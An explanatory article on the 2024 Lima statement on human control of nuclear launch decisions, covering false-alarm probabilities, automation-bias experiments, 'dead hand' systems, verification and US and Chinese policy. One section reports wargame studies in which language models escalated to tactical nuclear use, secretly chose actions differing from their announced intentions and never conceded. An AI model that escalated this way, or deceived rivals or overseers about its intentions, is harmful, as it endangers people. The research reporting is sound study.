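The Lima statement also omits the three measures that the United States had proposed a year earlier, although two of them, launch notices and a hotline, are of the kind that worked best between Washington and Moscow. China accepted only the American proposal on human control, which required no new action from anyone.

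### What they still disputed that day

The rest of the meeting shows that agreement on the sentence depended little on good relations. According to the American readout, Biden condemned North Korea's deployment of troops to fight for Russia and objected to China's support for the Russian arms industry. He called for an end to "destabilizing" Chinese military activity around Taiwan. He also raised Chinese trade practices, Americans detained in China and cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.

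Xi answered that there was no evidence for the "irrational claim" of Chinese cyberattacks and that China was itself a victim. He told the United States to stay out of disputes over islands in the South China Sea and to oppose Taiwanese independence "unequivocally". He also named four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. In the Chinese readout, these are "the most important guardrails" of the relationship. American officials usually use "guardrails" to mean hotlines and rules that keep any crisis from escalating.

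The two presidents also argued about AI hardware. Xi attacked Washington's "small yard, high fences" policy, which places strict export controls on a limited set of advanced technologies, including the best chips and the machines that make them. Biden defended it. Sullivan said the administration would keep the controls until its last day and urge Trump's team to keep them too.

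## What "human control" covers and what it leaves open

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* paraphrases the Lima statement as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Under this natural reading, a leader can keep that authority and still depend on machines for everything else. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, partly because states have not agreed on definitions.

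"Human control" has at least three plausible readings, from narrow to wide:

- A person gives the order. Software may supply all the information and all the options, provided that a human being makes the final choice.
- A person gives the order with time to think and with some information that does not depend wholly on the machine.
- People control the whole command system, from the sensors to the launch crews. They decide which tasks software performs, and they can check and overrule it at every stage.

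The Lima wording fits the narrow reading best, because it covers less than the Western promise of 2022. Still, control has to mean more than formal approval, because a president with only one alarming screen to go on and a minute to respond can refuse to launch but has little basis for doing so.

### Five hard cases

| Case | A person gives the order | The person has time and independent information | People control the whole command system |
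|---|---|---|---|
| An AI warning reports high confidence with four minutes left | Yes | Only if other evidence is at hand | Only if people can check how the software reached its rating |
| A leader switches on a fully automatic retaliation system in advance | Disputed | No | No |
| AI drafts the only options shown | Yes | Only if staff can supply others | Only if people can see what the software left out |
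| An autonomous cyber operation reaches a rival's NC3 | No order to judge | No order to judge, but the rival may lose information | Doubtful |
| An autonomous conventional strike hits nuclear forces | No order to judge | No order to judge | Doubtful |

A president who has four minutes left to decide and relies on an AI warning still gives the order personally, but may have no independent information if the radar data hasn't arrived. Consulting a second officer doesn't help if that officer is reading the same AI output. A separate radar track would help, as would an intelligence report on whether the rival's forces had been moving, if someone could interpret it in time.

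The retaliation system is the hardest case for the narrow reading. A leader who switches it on decides how to respond to a type of event, without seeing the event itself. If the sensors then registered some other disaster as a nuclear attack, nobody could correct the error. A government could still argue that the leader made the decision, just as a general who tells troops to fire if attacked has given an order. Perimeter, which probably kept its bunker crew, satisfies only the narrow reading.

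When AI drafts the options, much of the choice may be made before the leader sees them. Suppose software compares thousands of combinations of targets and presents three strikes of different sizes, but no plan for waiting. The president chooses freely, but only among those three. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that automated systems could reduce a leader's flexibility by narrowing the options. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, make a similar point about conventional weapons, arguing that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not cover advisory systems that shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. Human planners also narrow the options, but a president can ask the STRATCOM commander why one is missing. If software did the narrowing, the commander can answer only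 if the staff know what it discarded.

A cyber operation can endanger a rival's nuclear command without anyone ordering a nuclear strike. During a conventional war, for example, a program that spreads by itself through military networks could reach computers that also carry nuclear warnings. The attacker would have kept its promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons, since it used none, but the rival's officers may see their screens fail and conclude that a nuclear strike has begun. Horowitz and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, a deliberate act that crosses an adversary's red line without the attacker knowing it. Even the widest reading of human control mainly concerns a state's own command system and would have to be extended to protect another state's. The 1989 American-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities directly addressed interference with command networks,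 but only in peacetime.

Autonomous conventional weapons raise a similar problem. A drone hunting for missile launchers could destroy one that carries a nuclear missile, and Horowitz and colleagues discuss unmanned systems that might shadow or attack nuclear-armed submarines. The attacked state could not easily tell whether the strike was a mistake or the start of an attempt to disarm it. Both leaders would still control their own nuclear decisions, but the attacked state's leader would be much closer to having to make one. The Lima sentence about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" applies to such weapons but prohibits none of them.

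### How often an alarm would be real

A system can detect almost every attack and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real system. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, that the warning system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

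(0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. Over 100 million days, such a system would detect about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The system's "99.9% accuracy" is the chance that it raises an alarm if there is an attack. An officer might mistake this for the chance that there is an attack if the alarm sounds, which is what the officer needs to know. A person who accepts every alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and would make a mistaken report or order every 27 years on average, as often as the machine alone. Under the narrow reading of human control, this would count as a human decision. If the person could recognise nine out of ten false alarms, such mistakes would happen about every 270 years on average.

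| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms fall to one in a million days | 50% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000 | 91% |
| The same crisis also raises false alarms to one in 1,000 days | 50% |
| Two equally good, independent sensors must both raise an alarm | 99% |
| The same two sensors, but one in ten false alarms affects both | 9% |

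Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more credible, while improving detection makes almost no difference. The political situation matters just as much. The same alarm is far more credible in a severe crisis, although a crisis may also produce more false alarms because forces are moving and operators are nervous. Judging how severe the crisis is requires knowledge that infrared sensors do not provide. Petrov used this kind of knowledge when he reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles.

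The last two rows show why independent information matters. When a second, separate sensor confirms an alarm, the probability that the alarm is real rises from 1% to 99%, but a modest shared fault removes most of that gain. Software that combines satellite and radar data into a single confidence rating could introduce such a fault. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false alarms by checking the sensors directly.

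### Whether people question the machine

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Both have contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, in an organisation used to relying on the automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

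Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

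Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and more often when the task was harder. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. But switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because some of the advice was right and participants should have followed it.

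Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those rounds include some in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

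Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45% of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with them. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, although they showed less automation bias. Training is a plausible explanation for that difference, but the experiment did not test it, and the cadets took part three years after the public did.

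The cadets were also more sensitive than the public to the quality of the advice's source, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested. This could be dangerous with a warning system, though it is sensible with most tools. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning system that raised one false alarm in 27 years would have an excellent record, and many officers would serve a whole career without seeing it fail. The experiments also did not test what people do when a machine fails to raise an alarm it should, such as when it misses an attack.

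### Whether AI could buy time

Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Blair's timetable leaves a president no time to think when facing a missile from a nearby submarine. If software let the warning teams report after two minutes instead of four, and the later steps took no longer, the president would have two minutes. But radar still could not detect the missile until it rose above the radar's horizon, so the president might lack a second source of evidence. The military could also use the saved minutes to launch earlier.

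AI might prevent some false alarms but not others. A model trained on many satellite images might well have recognised the sunlight that set off the Soviet alarm in 1983. Simple checks might have caught the faulty chip that made the displayed number of incoming missiles jump from 2 to 200 in 1980. The 1979 false alarm would have been harder to catch because the data came from a test designed to look like a Soviet attack.

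*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises both sides of this debate. Optimists expect AI to process warning data more efficiently and to find weak points in a country's own command system. The gain in warning is smaller when the adversary has a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort. Pessimists reply that machine-learning systems are opaque and can be hacked, and that there is almost no real data on nuclear war to train them on.

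The lack of data also makes improvements hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, its operators would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. This assumes that false alarms occur at random and at a constant rate, and the count would have to start again after every major software update. Simulations can test a system much faster, but only against faults that someone has thought of. The difficulty of proving reliability is a serious objection to relying on AI to confirm an attack. It is a weaker objection to using AI to look for reasons to doubt an alarm, at least for a country that can safely wait, because an error would then delay a response instead of starting a war.

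### Retaliation without a leader

Some strategists would automate retaliation as well as warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, that the United States needs its own "dead hand", the common nickname for Perimeter. Their argument, which resembles the Soviet one for Perimeter, was that an enemy that expected retaliation in any case would have less reason to attack. They added that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles now leave less time to respond.

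Such a system could make a leader more cautious during a false alarm. A president who knows that a response will follow a real attack has less need to launch before the warheads land, so an automatic system could replace the riskier policy of launch on warning. But nobody could stop the system if it misread events after the leadership had lost contact. Survivable submarines and authority delegated in advance to officers can also assure retaliation, and they keep a person in the process, though an officer with delegated authority might fire without good reason.

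Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether an aggressor could exploit the same logic. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. They compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws away the steering wheel to show that he cannot swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly show that the aggressor cannot back down. They tested the idea in three experiments, first described in a preprint, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

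In the study's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that he had kept the final decision for himself, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO responded | Support for responding | Belief in an accidental launch |
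|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39% either way | 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

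The second survey used milder wording that no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision. The most puzzling result was that the MPs, who each considered both versions of the threat, thought the automated one no more likely to end in nuclear use but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

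The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on. A real government would struggle to get such proof, and Putin could claim to have given up control while keeping a secret override. The experiments therefore test a stronger threat than a target would probably face. Even so, they weaken the case that human control is always in a state's own interest. If automating unilaterally could win concessions from a rival, a reckless leader might prefer it to mutual human control, despite the risk of an accident.

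### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models are unlikely to receive launch authority, but military staff might ask them to draft options or predict how a rival will react. An early study by Rivera and co-authors (2024) had models play invented countries in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

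Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, made three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random rule replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

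At least one side made nuclear threats or raised its alert in every game. Claude reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule pushed its already extreme choices further. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

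GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The format may also have encouraged aggression. Every game produced a winner, and in their private reasoning the models often treated control of territory as the measure of success.

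Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with many more trials. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model advised and the wording of the question. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

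Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation responses. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The two studies are closer than these figures suggest, because a model has many chances to cross a threshold during a game. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is still well below Payne's rates, so the repeated contest itself probably made the models more aggressive.

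The models' inconsistency may matter more than their aggression if staff use them to draft options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted a model once could not know whether asking again would produce the same advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. That difference could reflect the countries' real policies as well as bias in the models.

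### How far the results apply to leaders

Survey experiments can show that changing one detail, such as who controls the launch, changes the average answer, but not what one president would do in a real emergency. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded to such changes in the same way as the public. Other studies they cite found that the two groups differed widely in how much they supported using nuclear weapons at all. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on a series of online experiments that began in 2019, finds no general human approach to nuclear use. Much depends on the context and the individual, so an average is a poor guide to what a particular leader would do.

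The aircraft experiments resemble a junior officer's work more than a president's, but they are still relevant because a president may hear about an attack only after such officers have judged the evidence. However, the cadets took part for a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes could not have started a war. It is unclear whether fear would make people check the machine more carefully or rely on it more.

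Simulations with language models provide even less evidence about leaders. They show how specific versions of models answer specific questions, which is useful to a military considering using those models. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same scenarios for comparison. They cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but a wargame does not show how those experts would behave in a real crisis either.

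AI Frontiers takes a more relaxed view, arguing that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political and military decisions, which films and studies overlook when they put AI in charge. This is a reasonable objection to treating Payne's games as forecasts. It is less convincing about false alarms, in which a leader could make a political decision to retaliate against an attack that never happened. The few false alarms that have occurred are better evidence of how officers behave under that pressure, but all the well-documented ones predate modern AI.

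## Whether the promise can be checked, and what each side has done since 2024

American satellites can find China's missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. Arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which was banned, from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked identical from outside. They did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Trained experts could check the detector's readings against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can establish in advance that an AI system will not do harm.

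### Counting missiles and inspecting code

Counting missiles works because each one is large, slow to build and in only one place at a time. Suppose a state promises to keep 400 silos empty but secretly loads 20. If inspectors open 18 silos at random each year, they have a 61% chance of finding a missile in the first year and an 85% chance within two years. Emptying the loaded silos before each visit would take time and heavy equipment, which satellites might see. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating.

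An inspector of launch software would have to establish that the computer they are shown is the one launch crews would use, that it runs the declared program, that this program cannot order a launch by itself, and that nobody will alter it afterwards. Each of these is hard to prove. A state could keep a second computer in another bunker with a copy of the program that differs by a single instruction. Copying takes seconds and leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Baker's history describes a similar weakness in an early system of nuclear inspections, which was designed around declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

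Checking that a program matches the declared version is the easiest part. The host could give inspectors a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole program. Changing even one character of the code would almost certainly produce a different string, so inspectors could confirm on later visits that the program was the same without reading it. But they could not learn from the hash what the program does. The host could also cheat by loading the declared version shortly before each visit and removing it afterward.

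Inspectors would have to study the program closely to learn what it does. If it were rule-based, they could try to trace every path from a warning to a launch order. A machine-learning system has no such paths to trace, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training. Researchers are trying to translate these values into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet provide conclusive evidence that experts in the field would generally accept. Neither government is likely to allow such close study anyway, because inspectors would also learn how to disable the system.

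Baker is more hopeful about checking hardware. He argues that, after considerable preparation, states could use mechanisms built into specialised chips to verify rules on the training of large AI models, with expense and loss of secrecy comparable to what they accepted in nuclear arms control. That approach suits training runs that need thousands of chips in large data centres, but a program that turns a warning into a launch order might run on one ordinary computer.

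### What states could show each other instead

Neither side can prove that it keeps humans in control, but each could offer evidence that makes the claim more believable. Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to provide, because the government chooses what to print and so exposes little. It shows what a government wants its officers and rivals to think its policy is. Both countries already publish it. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey of open sources for SIPRI, Saalman (2026) found that American documents describe the roles in nuclear command in detail, while Chinese ones contain more guiding principles than operational specifics. Doctrine is a better guide when thousands of officers train on it, since a government would find it awkward to teach them one procedure and plan to use another. But a government could still run a small secret programme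 that its manuals leave out, even if they are otherwise accurate.

A domestic law also exposes almost nothing beyond what the legislature will accept. The United States has passed such a law, and its government cannot repeal it quietly. A Chinese law would probably reassure Washington less, because no independent court or legislature supervises the party's Central Military Commission.

In a national "failsafe" review, a government's own experts search its nuclear weapons and command systems for faults that could lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, chaired one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022. A rival learns that the review took place and perhaps which general subjects it covered, but a government has good reason to keep the detailed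 findings secret because they would list its weaknesses. China has not publicly announced a comparable review. If it did, Washington could not check how thorough the work was, but even a superficial review might alert Chinese leaders to a dangerous shortcut.

Governments could also exchange testing standards. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop at which participants from AI companies, universities and government proposed sharing test data and evaluation methods. The paper argues that research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals can share safety research without giving away capability research. AI companies already publish some of their safety tests. The two militaries have not publicly exchanged tests for nuclear warning software, and the separation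 between safety and capability is less clear there. A collection of signals that once caused false alarms would help the other side make its own system safer, but would also show an attacker what confuses the sensors.

States have long invited foreign observers to conventional military exercises so that nobody mistakes the exercises for preparations to attack. Observers at a nuclear command exercise could watch officers wait for a human order, question a warning and reject a false one. But they would also learn how long each step takes and where the command posts are, and the host could switch off any software it did not want them to see. No publicly known exercise has given American and Chinese officers such access to each other's nuclear command. Shoker and colleagues propose tabletop exercises, in which officials from both sides discuss an invented crisis. These would be safer. They would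 reveal nothing about the machines themselves, but each side would learn how the other's officials reason about them.

Finally, each side could notify the other when AI causes an incident in or near its nuclear forces. This would reveal failures that no doctrine or law mentions, but a government would have to admit them and might expose a fault before repairing it. The closest precedent is the 1971 American-Soviet agreement, which left each government to decide which alarms to report. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 could carry such notices. A government must collect the information before it can share it. In June 2026, an American Senate committee proposed that the Pentagon keep a central record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

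### What the United States has said and enacted

STRATCOM's public position changed little after Lima. In October 2024 General Cotton said that AI would improve his command's decision-making, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Cotton repeated the 2022 human-in-the-loop promise to a Senate subcommittee. He also said that to make full use of AI, STRATCOM needed data scientists and computing platforms that could work at several levels of secrecy. That suggests the command was still some way from relying on it.

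Cotton's testimony is good evidence of policy in early 2025 but weaker evidence of how the systems work. Saalman notes that the administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025. When her survey appeared in February 2026, the administration had neither renewed the 2022 commitment in a review nor explicitly withdrawn it.

American policy also uses different words for conventional weapons. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over their use, because many missiles steer themselves after a person fires them. In 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for these weapons, since it implies that a person supervises the weapon until it hits its target. The distinction is reasonable for a guided missile, but Saalman points out that it could cause difficulty with equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear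 missions, such as some bombers.

The distinction is also hard to maintain in computer networks. The Pentagon's project to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, known as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that integrating NC3 is one of the project's five lines of effort. This doesn't establish that AI now shapes nuclear warnings or options, but it makes it plausible that software designed for conventional war will supply some of the information a president relies on.

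In December 2024, weeks after the Lima meeting, Congress passed a defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that included a clause on AI and nuclear weapons. The clause makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. These safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

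Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the American clause as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima. But the Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American clause covers how officers and crews carry out the order after a president has decided. Neither limits how far software may shape the decision, and the same section of the act supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning.

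The clause is in a statute but has little legal force. It says what US policy "should" be, with no penalty, spending ban or duty to report. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes it as "ensuring" that final authorisation remains under human control, a generous reading by a campaign group that says it helped develop the provision. Encode's work with the congressional committees also makes it unlikely that the Lima statement produced the clause. US policy had been moving in this direction for years. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

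Congress has considered stronger wording before and since.

| American text | What it requires | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision | Executive policy | Not explicitly withdrawn by February 2026 |
| House and Senate bills, 2023 | No federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | Would have been a binding limit on spending | Not enacted as proposed |
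| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute | Enacted |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | No use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Would be a binding prohibition | Unfinished in November 2026 |

The act for fiscal 2026 created an AI steering committee with a broad mandate and required it to report to Congress by the end of January 2027. According to LawAI, a research group on AI and law, the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Officials could use it to discuss AI in nuclear command, but it is not much of a safeguard.

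The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would be a much larger step. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted text that drew heavily on a Democratic bill, so the idea has support in both parties. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so software could still prepare every strike option that a president sees.

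The House committee's version is less specific about autonomous weapons and leaves more to the Pentagon. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected Congress to settle the authorisation act and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Until it does, Section 1638 remains the main law on the matter.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been removing restraints on military AI in general. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. None of these orders, as Liang describes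 them, permits a machine to launch nuclear weapons, but they make it less safe to assume that the Pentagon will keep older limits.

In September 2026 the United States also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. In June the Senate committee had proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems that would oversee training and doctrine and supply such forces to other commands. None of those tasks involves nuclear launches, though in a war with China such forces might strike nuclear weapons by mistake.

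### What is known about China

China appears to be building the ability to launch nuclear missiles before incoming warheads land. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes several large radar stations and infrared satellites that can detect long-range missiles, and assesses that China uses them to enable a counterstrike before the first warhead detonates. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, call this an early-warning counterstrike, which is a form of launch on warning. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it wants for its nuclear forces, while repeating that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

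China's no-first-use promise is compatible in principle with its new launch-on-warning posture if China treats a confirmed launch against it as the first use. But a false warning could lead China to break the promise while its leaders believed they were keeping it. The new posture also makes human control harder, because a Chinese leader would have only minutes to judge the sensor data before deciding whether to fire.

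Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm rule that two different kinds of sensor must both confirm an attack, a requirement the American military calls dual phenomenology. China now has the satellites and radars to follow such a rule. But researchers linked to its military, including a group that worked at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published studies on using machine learning to combine data from several sensors into one result. An officer who sees only the combined result cannot check one sensor against another, which American officers were able to do in 1979 and 1980.

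The studies are public, but the conclusion that Chinese commanders forgo separate confirmation is an inference. Richter and Tom acknowledge that a system that fuses data can still include a second check, and that such a secret system is hard to judge with confidence. The American warning system also combines satellite and radar data. It would matter whether Chinese operators can still see each sensor's result separately, but outsiders do not know.

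Other evidence suggests that China's military values speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom also mention praise for a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy who removed security measures that had slowed command and control. Those measures may have had nothing to do with human approval of a launch, but the praise suggests the institution may not welcome extra checks.

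Chinese specialists discuss false alarms. In 2021 one wrote in the military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, that the alarms of 1980 and 1983 were a warning against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Engineers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has an automated retaliation system, but they worry that Beijing may rely on better technology to prevent mistakes rather than on procedures that take time.

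There is less evidence on who would receive the warning and how an order would reach the launch units. According to Saalman, a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American Air Force research centre, concluded that orders in a nuclear campaign would "most likely" pass directly to those units from the Central Military Commission. Passing orders through fewer intermediate headquarters would make a launch faster but leave fewer officers in a position to question a mistaken order.

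Saalman found Chinese military contracts for an AI system to detect cyberattacks and a machine-learning platform for modelling and decision-making. In 2015 a state missile manufacturer began working on deep learning to recognise targets using data from several radars. None of this establishes that AI is part of Chinese nuclear command. Her survey also lists missiles and bombers that AI might improve, but for several of them the only evidence is that it would be useful. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, a US government broadcaster, that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. This is his assessment of the armed forces in general, not of nuclear launches specifically.

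China's public wording has become vaguer since Lima. In its 2025 arms control white paper, China asks states to ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", as it did in 2021, and that people bear ultimate responsibility. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons, which Saalman treats as a return to ambiguity. The omission is not a breach, because China has not withdrawn the Lima sentence and nuclear weapons are plainly relevant, but the white paper was an obvious place to repeat the promise.

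The American record is longer than the Chinese one because the United States publishes testimony, budgets and draft laws, which reveal its plans and internal disagreements. Outsiders have to piece together the Chinese record from technical articles and contracts whose connection to the nuclear force is often uncertain. The difference in length is therefore not evidence that the United States relies more on AI in nuclear command or that China has been more careful. Neither record contains proof that a government has handed the launch decision to a machine, and neither could rule it out.

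### Whether an unchecked promise matters

Sceptics argue that the Lima statement therefore changes nothing, because a leader who wants to automate a launch system can do so in secret. The American record gives this argument some support. The United States had made a broader commitment two years before Lima, and Cotton repeated that earlier text to the Senate. American policy would probably be much the same without the Lima statement.

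Defenders reply that the promise can guide the many people within a government who need instructions. An engineer has to know whether a new warning program may send an order directly to a missile unit, and a public promise by the head of state makes it easier to write a requirement for human approval into the design. The principle would then affect thousands of small choices that no foreign inspector will see. This is plausible, but outsiders know of no Chinese or American design that changed because of the Lima promise. Beijing's return to more general language in 2025 also gives Chinese engineers less guidance than the sentence Xi approved a year earlier.

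An American officer who wanted to refuse an automatic trigger would probably find Section 1638 more useful than the Lima statement, because it is a law passed by Congress. A Chinese general could quote Xi's own words, but that wouldn't help if Xi himself wanted the trigger, and Chinese officers have little freedom to argue with him.

Defenders also hope the statement sets a standard by which others can assign blame. Blame would do little good after a nuclear war, but it could matter after a smaller incident, such as an automated warning that sent bombers into the air. Investigators would first need to find out what the machine did. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets, and similar records in NC3 could show whether anyone had questioned a warning. The country that held those records would probably keep them secret from its rival.

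Blaming a government for breaking the promise also requires a clearer rule than the Lima sentence provides. SIPRI recommends that governments go beyond the phrase "human in the loop", define how much control they require and set red lines for the use of AI in nuclear systems. Liao, writing about military AI in general, expects commanders under pressure to start relying on a machine's recommendations if leaders do not specify which decisions people must make. A government could then let human control weaken without deciding to abandon it, and its rival would have no particular act to condemn.

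Perry World House argued in November 2026 that armed forces absorb AI slowly, because a military gains an advantage from a new technology mainly by fitting it into training, doctrine and everyday routines. If that is right, a more detailed agreement could still keep up with AI by addressing how organisations use it, without having to anticipate what the next model can do. For example, it could require that warning officers train without AI assistance or always see the satellite and radar results separately.

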